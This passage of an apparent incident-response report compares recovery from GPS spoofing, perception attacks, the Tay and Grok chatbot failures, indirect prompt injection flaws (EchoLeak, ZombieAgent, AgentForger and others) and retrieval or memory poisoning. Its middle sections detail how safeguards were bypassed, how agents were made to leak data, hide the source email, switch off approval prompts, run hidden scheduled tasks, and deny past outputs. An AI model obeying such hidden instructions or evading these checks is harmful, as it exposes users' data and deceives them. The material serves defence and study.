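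An adaptive attacker can remain undetected for longer than the window covers. In a simulated test, Dash and colleagues increased the false signal gradually from the tenth second of the flight, and the alarm came only at the 25th. By then DeLorean had stored corrupted states as trusted ones, and the drone was 3.28 metres off its path. It still recovered, because this error was well within the 10 metres that the researchers allow. A 5-metre margin would have left only 1.72 metres, enough for less than nine seconds of drift instead of 25.

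Choi and colleagues had the same problem with their real rover. They gave it a satellite position wrong by about 0.00001 degrees of longitude, roughly a metre at the equator, and kept the error just below the detection threshold as the rover drove straight. The rover drifted to the right, and the software detected the attack only when the rover made a sharp turn that the attacker had not foreseen. Isolating the false signal stopped the drift but could not remove the accumulated error. To correct this error, Choi and colleagues suggest restarting the system or taking a new position from the surroundings or nearby vehicles.

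The attack had therefore stopped well before correct service could resume, and the remaining time depended on finding an independent source of position. Airliners may offer a comparison from outside AI. Some of their onboard systems reportedly stay wrong after the aircraft leaves an area of false satellite-navigation signals, as one would expect if a false position or time had entered a stored estimate.

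### Cameras and other learned perception

*Recovery-by-Learning* replaces the equations of motion with a deep-learning model, which estimates the machine's state from past data and from overlapping information in different kinds of sensor. Operators can then protect a machine whose equations they don't know, but they don't have the kind of error limit that Zhang and colleagues rely on unless somebody can establish one for the learned model.

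Self-driving cars are a harder case because they use learned models to recognise what is around them. *SoK* (2026), a review of 20 ways to attack vehicle perception, covers specially shaped objects as well as light beams and radio signals that feed false data to radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Some of these attacks make the car detect an object that doesn't exist, and others hide a real one.

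Rolling the state forward helps little against such attacks. The car can estimate its own position well from its commands, but it cannot use them to tell whether a pedestrian has stepped into the road. An old camera image may not show the pedestrian either, since they may have arrived after it was taken. The car needs another current view of the same scene, usually from a different sensor.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack on this remedy. It combines two known techniques, using light to create a phantom object in the camera image and false laser returns to create one for the LiDAR. If both sensors report the same phantom, a check for disagreement between them will not detect the attack, so there is no obvious reason to isolate either sensor. DeLorean's diagnosis would not help, because a phantom obstacle needn't conflict with the car's own position or speed.

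*REVIVE* (2026), the most recent attempt at recovery for learned perception, deals with a simpler attack, in which a vandal has covered or dirtied one camera lens. It assumes that the other sensors, the software and the stored images remain sound. It restores the image before the object-recognition model receives it, so the model needs no change. If confidence in the restored image is low, the car should fall back on its other sensors, drive in a reduced mode or stop safely. *REVIVE* tests whether the restored image is good enough for recognising objects, but not whether the car can complete a manoeuvre with it. Even a good restoration is a temporary measure until somebody cleans the lens.

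## Two chatbots that repeated abuse from users' posts, Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025

Taking a chatbot offline may not undo all the effects of bad input, because some chatbots learn from what people write to them. Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok both read public posts on Twitter (now X) and repeated abuse from them. Tay never returned to public service, while Grok was apparently answering again within days. One possible explanation is that Tay had learned from its users and Grok had not, but the evidence for this is weaker than the popular account of Tay suggests.

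### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft built Tay to chat in the manner of a young American woman, for the entertainment of people aged 18 to 24.

- *Wednesday 23 March 2016:* Microsoft launches Tay on Twitter and on two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. Within hours, Tay is posting racist and sexist messages.
- *Less than 16 hours after the launch:* Microsoft takes Tay offline.
- *Thursday 24 March:* Microsoft announces that it is working on fixes.
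- *Friday 25 March:* Microsoft apologises and sets a condition for Tay's return.
- *Wednesday 30 March:* Tay comes back by accident and goes offline again.
- *December 2016:* Microsoft releases a different chatbot, Zo. It never restores Tay's public service.

The 16-hour figure comes from Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, which also reports that Microsoft first tried deleting the worst tweets. Microsoft could hardly have kept up, because Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft withdrew it, or about 100 a minute.

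*Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's apology of 25 March, is the main first-hand source. It blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability during Tay's first 24 hours. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with various groups of users, but admitted to "a critical oversight" for this specific attack. The company did not explain what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out. Users clearly provoked Tay on purpose, but claims about how far they coordinated and what they exploited rest on Microsoft's word.

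### What Tay could have kept from its users

CNNMoney (2016) reported that Tay posted whatever a user wrote after telling it to "repeat after me", and that it also picked up new language from conversations and learned to respond in new ways. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* likewise reports that Tay parroted users at first and later produced abuse of its own.

Tay's repetition of text on request is well documented and required no memory. Whether Tay also learned from users is harder to assess, because "learning" could describe several mechanisms. Tay may have used only earlier messages in the same conversation, stored a profile of each user, or added what people wrote to something all its conversations shared, such as its weights or a common collection of replies. One user's abuse would have appeared in replies to strangers only in the last case, which is also the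 only one where Microsoft would have had to clean or replace the shared material.

The published evidence doesn't settle which of these happened. Tay's website said that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. That sounds more like building a profile of each user than changing the whole system. Microsoft said in its apology that it expected the AI to "get better and better" through more interaction, but staff could have made those improvements themselves between versions.

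Individual tweets also provide little evidence of whether Tay retained what users told it. In an example from Ethics Unwrapped, a user wrote to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon tweeted the same claim as a fact. The example doesn't identify whom Tay was replying to. A reply to somebody else would mean that Tay had kept the claim, but the earlier message would be enough to explain a reply to the same user. Tay also posted both that it hated feminists and that it loved feminism. A system that mostly echoed whoever was writing to it would produce such contradictions, although Microsoft's staff may also have intervened in some replies.

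*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) treats Tay as a case of data poisoning, in which interaction with users quickly redirected the model's behaviour. This may well be right, but Microsoft has not published anything showing that users' tweets reached Tay's training data. Nobody can say with confidence whether Tay was an input-data attack, a poisoning attack or both.

### The accidental return

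A week after its launch, Tay briefly ran in public again, presumably after Microsoft had changed something. Meyer reported in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016) that it posted one tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police, but nothing racist or misogynistic. It then began replying to itself and several other accounts, repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until they stopped and the account became private. Microsoft told CNBC that it had put Tay back online by accident during testing.

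The absence of racist tweets might mean that the abuse had not stayed in the system, but it might equally mean that Microsoft had restored a clean copy or added a filter, or that Tay was replying to itself too often for anyone to provoke it. The loop was a separate failure. Tay's tweets contained its own username, so it could treat each one as a new message to answer. This could happen without any stored corruption, and disconnecting the account was enough to stop it.

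### Grok's faulty update

Grok replies on X when a user mentions its account in a post. Its input includes instructions from xAI, known as the system prompt, and posts from the thread containing the mention. The reply is y = f(p, t, w), where p is the system prompt, t is the posts from the thread, and w is again the weights.

According to xAI, an update to code outside the language model changed p by adding old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI blamed. One told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The third read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." In a hostile thread, Grok therefore followed the hostility of earlier posts when it should have refused to join in.

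A faulty update exposed Grok to bad input, and there is no proof of an organised attack. Some users took advantage of the update, and xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching Grok off. The Daily Dot reports that the account behind the best-known exchange was probably fake. But people had been posting abuse on X long before the update, and that alone had not produced replies like these on such a scale.

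| Pacific time, July 2025 | Hours since the update | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July, about 23:00 | 0 | The faulty update takes effect |
| 8 July, morning | 13 at most | xAI notices the replies and starts investigating |
| 8 July, about 15:13 | 16.2 | xAI disables Grok on X |
| 8 July, about 16:00 | 17 | Grok's account announces that xAI is removing the posts |
| 11 July | Under 96 | Grok is reportedly answering users again |
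| 11 July, late evening | About 96 | xAI publishes its explanation |

The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes xAI as saying the update was active for 16 hours. This matches the time until xAI disabled Grok, so it measures how long the harm took to stop, not how long correct service took to resume. At least three hours passed between xAI noticing the replies and disabling Grok. xAI doesn't say when it declared an incident, so it is unclear whether it would have met Microsoft's one-hour target.

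Accounts of how xAI contained Grok differ slightly. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reports that Grok could still reply with images but not with text, whereas xAI says it disabled the bot on X altogether.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the replies changed. It then deleted the added instructions, reran simulated versions of the threads that had set off the abuse, and introduced more monitoring and checks before release. It also claims to have "refactored the entire system", or reorganised the code. None of these steps involved retraining the model.

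xAI's explanation doesn't say when replies resumed. The best evidence is from The Intercept (2025), which reported on 11 July that Grok had begun giving users answers that denied the incident. If those answers appeared on X, Grok was back within about three days of its withdrawal. They may instead have come from Grok's separate app, which xAI says the fault did not affect. Either way, a chatbot that denies its own recent posts has resumed service without resuming entirely correct service.

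### Doubts about xAI's account

No independent investigator has published a check of the faulty code, and the company's explanation changed over four days. In its 8 July statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company mentioned training and thanked users for helping it to "quickly identify and update the model". It later said the cause was independent of the model. Between the two statements, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact, which fits the later account fairly well. Grok's own output had attributed the behaviour to "an earlier model iteration", but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence.

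The Daily Dot mentions strange replies from as early as 5 July, two days before the update. These may have been unrelated to the fault. But Musk had announced an improved Grok on 4 July, and around that time xAI changed the bot's regular instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company removed that line after the abuse. The old code may therefore have made an existing problem much worse rather than causing all of it.

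Grok had already failed in a similar way in May 2025, when it repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and afterwards made the prompt public. Publishing the prompt did not prevent a separate piece of code from adding other instructions two months later.

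Even if xAI's account is accurate, its phrase "independent of the underlying language model" could mislead. The update didn't change the model's weights, but the model still wrote the abuse when its instructions and the thread encouraged it. Deleting the instructions restored the previous behaviour but didn't necessarily make the model better at refusing.

### Where the bad input remained

The bad input does not appear to have stayed in Grok's model, but the posts stayed on X, where a user could ask Grok to join the same thread again. Those threads also contained Grok's own abusive replies. xAI repaired some of the damage by deleting those replies, which also removed text that Grok might have read again.

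During the incident, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name spread widely in news coverage and jokes. On 15 July, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI explained that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. One system's output had thus become bad input for its successor a week later, although xAI had already removed the original fault. xAI couldn't remove the meme from the web, so it changed Grok 4's prompts.

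The two cases differ partly in how much the companies disclosed. xAI named the lines it removed, but there is no comparable account of what Microsoft deleted, restored or rewrote for Tay. Microsoft also never published the cause of Tay's abusive posts, so outsiders cannot tell whether its model needed any repair.

### Why Microsoft left Tay switched off

Even if users' abuse changed Tay's weights, Microsoft could have restored the version it launched on 23 March, assuming it kept a copy. Tay had been public for less than 16 hours, so little learning would have been lost. Corrupted weights might explain a delay of some days, but they can't explain why Tay stayed off for good.

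A restored Tay would also have had the same vulnerability, and thousands of people now knew how to exploit it. Learning from users makes this problem worse, because attackers exploited the very feature Microsoft wanted to test. Switching learning off would have made Tay safer but defeated its purpose. The learning explanation is plausible in this weaker form, in which Microsoft may have been able to repair Tay quickly but not to prevent the same thing from happening again.

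Microsoft promised to bring Tay back "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent". It did not say that the model was beyond repair, and it was testing Tay again within a week. That test is evidence that Microsoft had not immediately decided to abandon Tay to protect its reputation.

Concern for its reputation could still have determined how confident Microsoft needed to be before bringing Tay back. Tay was an experiment for entertainment, so few people would have suffered from its absence, while a second round of racist tweets would have embarrassed Microsoft badly. Tay's accidental return was then another public failure for the company. No published document shows how Microsoft weighed these factors, so either explanation is possible.

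Grok may have returned quickly because xAI had found specific instructions to delete, which made a repair easier. But xAI also had a flagship product to put back into service and a higher tolerance for controversy than Microsoft, and comparing only two chatbots cannot show how much each of these factors mattered.

Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, provides a little more evidence. Microsoft released it to the public nine months after Tay's launch, starting on Kik, a messaging app where an offensive reply would at first reach only the people in that chat. Tay's replies on Twitter had been public from the start.

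## Hidden instructions in mail and documents read by AI assistants

Grok's abusive posts were public, so xAI knew about them by the next morning, but an assistant that reads someone's mail can fail with no visible sign. If a stranger's email contains hidden instructions and the assistant follows them, the assistant may send confidential files to an attacker while giving its user an ordinary answer. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a language model's input and the model treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect when the attacker can't use the assistant directly and leaves the text in something the assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation.

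In most well-documented cases, researchers found and reported the flaw before any known attacker had used it. The published dates therefore show how long vendors took to fix the flaws, but are little help in estimating how long recovery from a real attack would take.

### Why a model mistakes a message for an instruction

An assistant that summarises a mailbox receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails as one long sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts the tokens that follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains that nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. His example is a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. If an applicant hides a request for approval in a CV, the model may act on it as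 if the recruiter had written it.

SQL injection, an older attack on databases, also passes off data as commands, but developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation. Developers can make an attack harder by marking outside text as data or by training the model to give it less authority. But the marks are only more tokens, and the model may still follow instructions in the text between them.

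Deleting the email restores normal answers, but another email with different wording may then work just as well.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a worker's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak internal data, and named the flaw EchoLeak. The attack worked if the worker asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the worker never clicked on anything.

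*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers got past three safeguards in Copilot. The first was a classifier that checked incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers worded the instructions in their email as a normal request to a human reader. The second removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The third blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers had Copilot put confidential data in an image's address and sent the request for that image through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. Displaying the answer triggered the request automatically, which sent the data out. The instructions also made Copilot leave the email out of its answer, so the user couldn't see where they had come from.

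- *January 2025:* Aim reports the flaw to Microsoft.
- *April 2025:* Microsoft attempts a first fix. On 9 April it reserves the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), which gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10.
- *May 2025:* Microsoft discovers further problems around the flaw, and later deploys a full fix on its own servers.
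- *11 June 2025:* Microsoft and Aim publish.

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said the repair took five months and called that very slow (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The report came in January and the fix in May, between 90 and 150 days later, so he was either rounding up or counting to publication.

Reddy and Gujral give only a second-hand account of Microsoft's changes. Copilot now strips the overlooked type of link and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop it from using external messages in some situations. Neither change alters the model's weights.

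Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the issue before it affected any customers, who did not need to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. This is plausible, since Microsoft runs the servers and can search their records. But the statement to Goldman doesn't explain how Microsoft checked, and a victim would have seen almost no sign of an attack.

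### ZombieAgent and a repair that did not hold

On 18 June 2025 the security firm Radware told OpenAI about ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that let an attacker extract data from a user's Gmail inbox with one email. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, although OpenAI did not tell Radware about it until 3 September. The patch blocked ShadowLeak, but Radware then found a way around it "with modest effort", according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, and called the revived attack ZombieAgent.

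ZombieAgent sent data out one character at a time, using web addresses that the attacker had prepared. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails the agent could open. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the fix to 16 December 2025. According to The Register's January 2026 coverage, Radware had reported the bug to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, 81 days before the fix. Radware's own announcement of 8 January (Radware, 2026) omits the report date.

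Radware also showed that ZombieAgent could plant rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory that would keep working after the user deleted the email. Those rules have to be removed separately from blocking the route used to send data out. The whole attack ran on OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own firewalls and logs would not have recorded it.

Miggo Security found a flaw in Google's Gemini that restricting links would not have stopped. Its researchers hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company calendars. The Hacker News says the flaw has been fixed but doesn't give dates for the report or the repair, so the time the fix took can't be compared with the other cases.

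### Blocking a message, closing an exit and reducing the whole class

Once somebody has identified a malicious email, an administrator can usually delete it from every mailbox and block its sender within minutes. This step requires no new software and is easy to undo, but it protects only against that email. The cases above have no published times for this step because there was no attack to stop.

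Closing the route by which data leaves takes longer but protects against many different emails. Willison argues in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that the danger comes from combining private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. If the assistant has no way to send data out, a hidden instruction can't deliver the data to the attacker, though it may still distort an answer or trigger some other action.

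For a cloud service, the vendor does most of this work. Engineers have to block the leak without breaking the links and images in legitimate answers for every customer. They also have to find other ways data could get out, including through trusted services such as the one in Teams. Gruss said some of the delay with EchoLeak came from the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them.

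Once a fix on the vendor's servers is ready, it can reach everyone without customers having to install it. Microsoft's advisory on another Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, likewise requires no customer action. Customers can't speed up such a fix, but they may be able to disconnect the assistant from their mail while they wait. That would stop the attack quickly, but they would lose the feature they bought.

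It is unclear how long it will take to reduce this whole class of attack. Gruss blames a flaw in the basic design of agents, which handle trusted and untrusted text together. He thinks a lasting solution would require either models that separate the two better or applications with mandatory controls around the model. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak and OpenAI's repair of ZombieAgent were narrower and still took weeks or months.

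### AgentForger and what remains after the message is gone

Deleting a message doesn't undo what an assistant has already done because of it. AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, is an example, although it required the victim to click a link and did not require the assistant to read a message. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), these agents can run in the cloud on a schedule, use connected apps and ask for approval when needed.

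Security researchers at Zenity Labs found that a link to the tool for building agents could contain instructions, which the tool carried out as soon as the page opened. In their test, the tool created an agent with access to accounts that the victim had already connected, including Outlook. It also switched off Outlook's approval requests, which should have stopped the instructions, and put the agent into service.

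Every five minutes, the agent checked the victim's inbox for new tasks from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. It no longer needed the original link, and the victim didn't have to open ChatGPT again.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June, a date The Hacker News also gives. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) says OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. This kept attackers from creating more agents in the same way, but would not by itself have deleted an existing one.

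If an attacker had created such an agent on 4 June, it would have run 288 times a day. By 23 July, when Zenity published the flaw and the victim could first have read about it, the agent would have run about 14,100 times. Deleting the phishing email on the first day would not have stopped it. Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

The customer has to find a forged agent in a list of the organisation's agents and unpublish or delete it. Until then, blocking the attacker's address should stop new tasks, and disconnecting the accounts should stop the agent from reaching mail and files. Neither measure recovers data that has already been taken. Owners of any passwords the agent found must change them. Colleagues who received phishing messages from the victim's account may also have been tricked. The Gemini flaw would have left less to clean up, but the event containing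 the meeting summary would have stayed in the calendar after the user deleted the invitation.

### What report-to-fix times measure

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 days |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025; confirmed to Radware on 3 September | About 6 to 7 weeks; 77 days to confirmation |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
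| AgentForger | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days |

These times measure how long the vendor knew about a flaw that an attacker could still have used. They don't measure restoration time, because no system is known to have been under attack. Copilot served its users normally during the months Microsoft worked on EchoLeak. If an attack had been under way, Microsoft could have switched off the affected feature much sooner, and would have had a stronger reason to.

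The full exposure was also longer than the table shows, because each flaw existed before anyone reported it. Aim's researchers had studied Copilot for about three months before they reported EchoLeak. For an organisation that was actually attacked, restoration time would start with the first successful message, which could come months before the report or after it.

Data theft also doesn't show up on a curve of service over time. An assistant that leaks files while answering every question correctly would seem to lose no service, so response teams need to count the leaked records separately.

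OpenAI probably fixed AgentForger so quickly because the fault was in the software around the model. A link should not have been able to start the builder, and removing one parameter prevented that. EchoLeak combined several weaknesses, one of which was that the model could not distinguish an email from an instruction. But four flaws at two companies are too few to rule out staffing or urgency as the reason for the difference in repair times.

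### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection completely

David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection can be. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the likelihood and impact of an attack. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

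He puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what the system can do, regardless of what the model has read. One rule he discusses is that a model processing an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. If Copilot had followed this rule, it could have summarised a stranger's email but not searched the company's files while handling it. The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it makes the assistant less useful, since people often want to compare an outside message with internal documents.

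Vendors argue for several layers of defence. Microsoft said after EchoLeak that it was adding more, and Zenity says no single control reliably stops prompt injection. Zenity has a commercial interest in this view because it sells monitoring for AI agents, but the argument is reasonable. If one layer misses the hidden instruction, another may stop data from being sent out, and a third may detect unusual activity.

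EchoLeak got through several layers of defence. An attacker can do this by beating the layers one at a time. Suppose three filters each stop 90 per cent of attempts, independently of one another. Only one attempt in 1,000 should get through all three. But if the attacker can see which filter stopped an attempt, and keeps whatever worked against the earlier ones, each filter takes about ten tries to beat, or around 30 in total. David C recommends logging failed calls to tools and other software, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failures may give an early warning. This won't help if the attacker practises on their own account with the same product.

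A layer that only raises an alarm may also react too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of the Manus agent by researchers at Salt Labs. Manus detected an ordinary hidden instruction in an email and warned its owner. When the researchers disguised harmless code in an unusual format, Manus ran the code before giving the warning. The flaw has since been fixed.

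### Attacks outside laboratories in 2026

Attackers were clearly trying prompt injection in 2026, but @IT's *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？* reports few confirmed cases of successful compromise. It also cites Google's finding that malicious prompt injections in a large archive of web pages became 32 per cent more common between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42, a threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found instructions to AI systems hidden on many public websites. Some of the instructions were meant to get advertisements approved or to push phishing pages up the search results.

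Other reports mostly describe preparation and attempts, which don't prove that an agent has obeyed a hidden instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

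@IT also describes a test in which researchers sent false error reports to users of Sentry, a tool that monitors software for errors. AI agents at more than 100 companies acted on the reports and installed software. It only tried to contact the researchers' server, but criminals could have used the same method to steal passwords. Sentry acknowledged the weakness and blocked a specific pattern, but didn't attempt a comprehensive fix. Blocking a pattern is the quickest of the three kinds of repair, but attackers can still use other wordings.

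In October 2026, the firm Forever Security said it had caught a real attack. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm found a file of malicious instructions for coding agents in a customer's downloads folder and stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The firm could not determine how the file got there. It reproduced the attack with two widely used coding agents and said their makers had nothing to patch, because the agents are supposed to follow files of this type. The customer can delete the file immediately, but a website may be able to put another one in the same folder.

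Some add-ons that people install for their agents also contain hidden instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security of 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the servers it flagged as suspicious among those that connect agents to outside tools, 22 per cent contained prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, though this figure doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions. In 82 per cent, the first version that the researchers saw was already malicious. An operator who discovers such a server therefore usually has no clean earlier version to restore and has to remove or replace it.

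## Poisoned documents and memories that an AI system keeps

Blocking the attacker doesn't restore correct answers if an AI system has already stored a false document or instruction, such as the rules that the ZombieAgent attack could plant in ChatGPT's memory. Most of the evidence on cleaning retrieval stores and memories comes from laboratory tests where researchers planted the false material themselves. But Microsoft has found companies trying to influence the memories of real users' assistants.

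### How a retrieval store works

A retrieval store lets a language model answer from documents outside its training data. Software splits each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too, finds the passages with the closest vectors (often the top five), and adds them to the language model's input.

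One measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the question "How do I return a sofa?" becomes (0.8, 0.6). A passage on refunds at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, and one on opening hours at (1, 0) scores 0.80. If an attacker begins a passage with the question itself, the passage's vector may be close to (0.8, 0.6) and score nearly 1. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoned texts built this way, in which one part repeats the question so that the system retrieves the text and the other leads the model to the false answer.

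The attacker doesn't need many poisoned texts. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists a research attack, AgentPoison, that succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time with less than 0.1 per cent of the store poisoned.

### How an assistant's long-term memory differs

People or automatic imports usually fill a retrieval store, but an assistant writes much of its long-term memory itself. It may save a user's preferences, details of past projects or standing instructions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of memory poisoning, describes the cycle in two formulas. Before session t, the system fetches

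cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the user's request, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory as the previous session left it, and ρ is the search. After the session, it saves

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where τₜ is the record of the session and U stands for whatever extracting and merging the memory software does.

Suppose the assistant reads a poisoned web page in session 5. The page is part of τ₅, so its false claim may enter M₅. From session 6 onwards, a perfect filter blocks every poisoned page, but the assistant can still fetch the claim from M₅. If it repeats the claim in its answer, the claim becomes part of τ₆, and the software may save it again in different words. The number of false memories can therefore grow even after the attack has stopped.

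An attacker may not need access to the memory either. In MINJA, a research attack that CoSAI uses as a case study, the attacker only chats with an agent like any other user. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write and store faulty reasoning, which it later retrieves when somebody else asks about, say, a particular patient. The false record looks like the agent's own work. Such an attack depends on users sharing a memory.

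### The cleaning procedure

A full clean-up has eight steps.

1. *Freeze writing.* Staff stop the system from saving new documents or memories. They also stop it from answering if wrong answers could do serious harm.
2. *Preserve evidence.* They copy the store, its vectors and the logs before deleting anything.
3. *Find the wrong outputs.* They start from users' complaints and search the logs for similar questions and answers.
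4. *Trace the outputs to stored items.* They check which passages or memories the system retrieved for each wrong answer.
5. *Remove or roll back.* They quarantine the false items, or return the whole store to an earlier copy.
6. *Rebuild the vectors.* They recompute the search index from approved documents, because deleting a file from a shared folder can leave its passages and vectors in the index.
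7. *Replay the failed questions.* They ask each one again, several times and in different wordings.
8. *Reopen.* They allow writing again after closing the attacker's route into the store.

Under CoSAI's sample procedures, when items in a retrieval store carry false tags, responders remove a suspect item from the vector index, a person reviews it, and the team rebuilds the index for the items that pass. For a poisoned memory, responders suspend access to the affected part, isolate the session and send analysts a snapshot of the memory along with the attacker's suspected questions. The analysts check the suspect records against earlier, sound ones before deleting or relabelling them. Another of the procedures, for attacks on either kind of store, also has responders reset the agent's state if necessary.

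None of these procedures includes time limits. All of them start when a monitor flags a suspicious item, but an operator may have only a customer's complaint. They also go from cleaning to logging the incident without retesting the questions that produced bad answers, although CoSAI's general advice includes trying to reproduce the attack before returning the system to service.

Replaying is worth the time because a deletion can fail without anyone noticing. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) connected five memory systems to a common interface. One of them, Cognee, gives each record an internal identifier but doesn't return it to the program that added the record. When the interface tried to delete a Cognee record by its identifier, nothing happened.

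Rebuilding a large index can take hours. Munirathinam measured a median of 37.8 milliseconds to store one short fact on a laptop. At that rate, the laptop would take about 10.5 hours to store one million passages one after another, though an operator's servers should be much faster.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a stored text

Reading a million passages to find five false ones is impractical, so tracing tools work backwards from a wrong answer. RAGForensics, built by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, starts when a user reports a question and its wrong answer. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question and prompts a language model to judge whether each one is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets the suspect passages aside, retrieves five again, and stops once it has found five that pass.

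The researchers tested RAGForensics with three attacks on three collections of questions and documents, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 per cent of texts correctly, missing at most 3.2 per cent of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagging 0.4 to 2.7 per cent of the legitimate ones. Simpler methods did much worse against most of the attacks. Asking the model which texts it had used missed up to a third of the poisoned ones, and a strict test for unusual wording missed all of them in five of the nine combinations.

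If RAGForensics checks five legitimate passages for each question, its false positive rate of 2.7 per cent means that it wrongly flags about one passage for every seven questions. Operators should therefore quarantine flagged passages until somebody has checked them.

Tracing the poisoned texts should be quick. RAGForensics needs about ten judgements when a question has five poisoned texts, and about 45 when it has 40. Assuming two seconds per judgement, that takes about 20 or 90 seconds. Users will probably take much longer to notice and report the wrong answer.

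After removing the suspect texts, the operator asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the researchers conclude that the model itself is at fault, not an attack. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, since a single missed text could produce the same answer. RAGForensics also cannot trace attacks that aim for random errors instead of one chosen answer.

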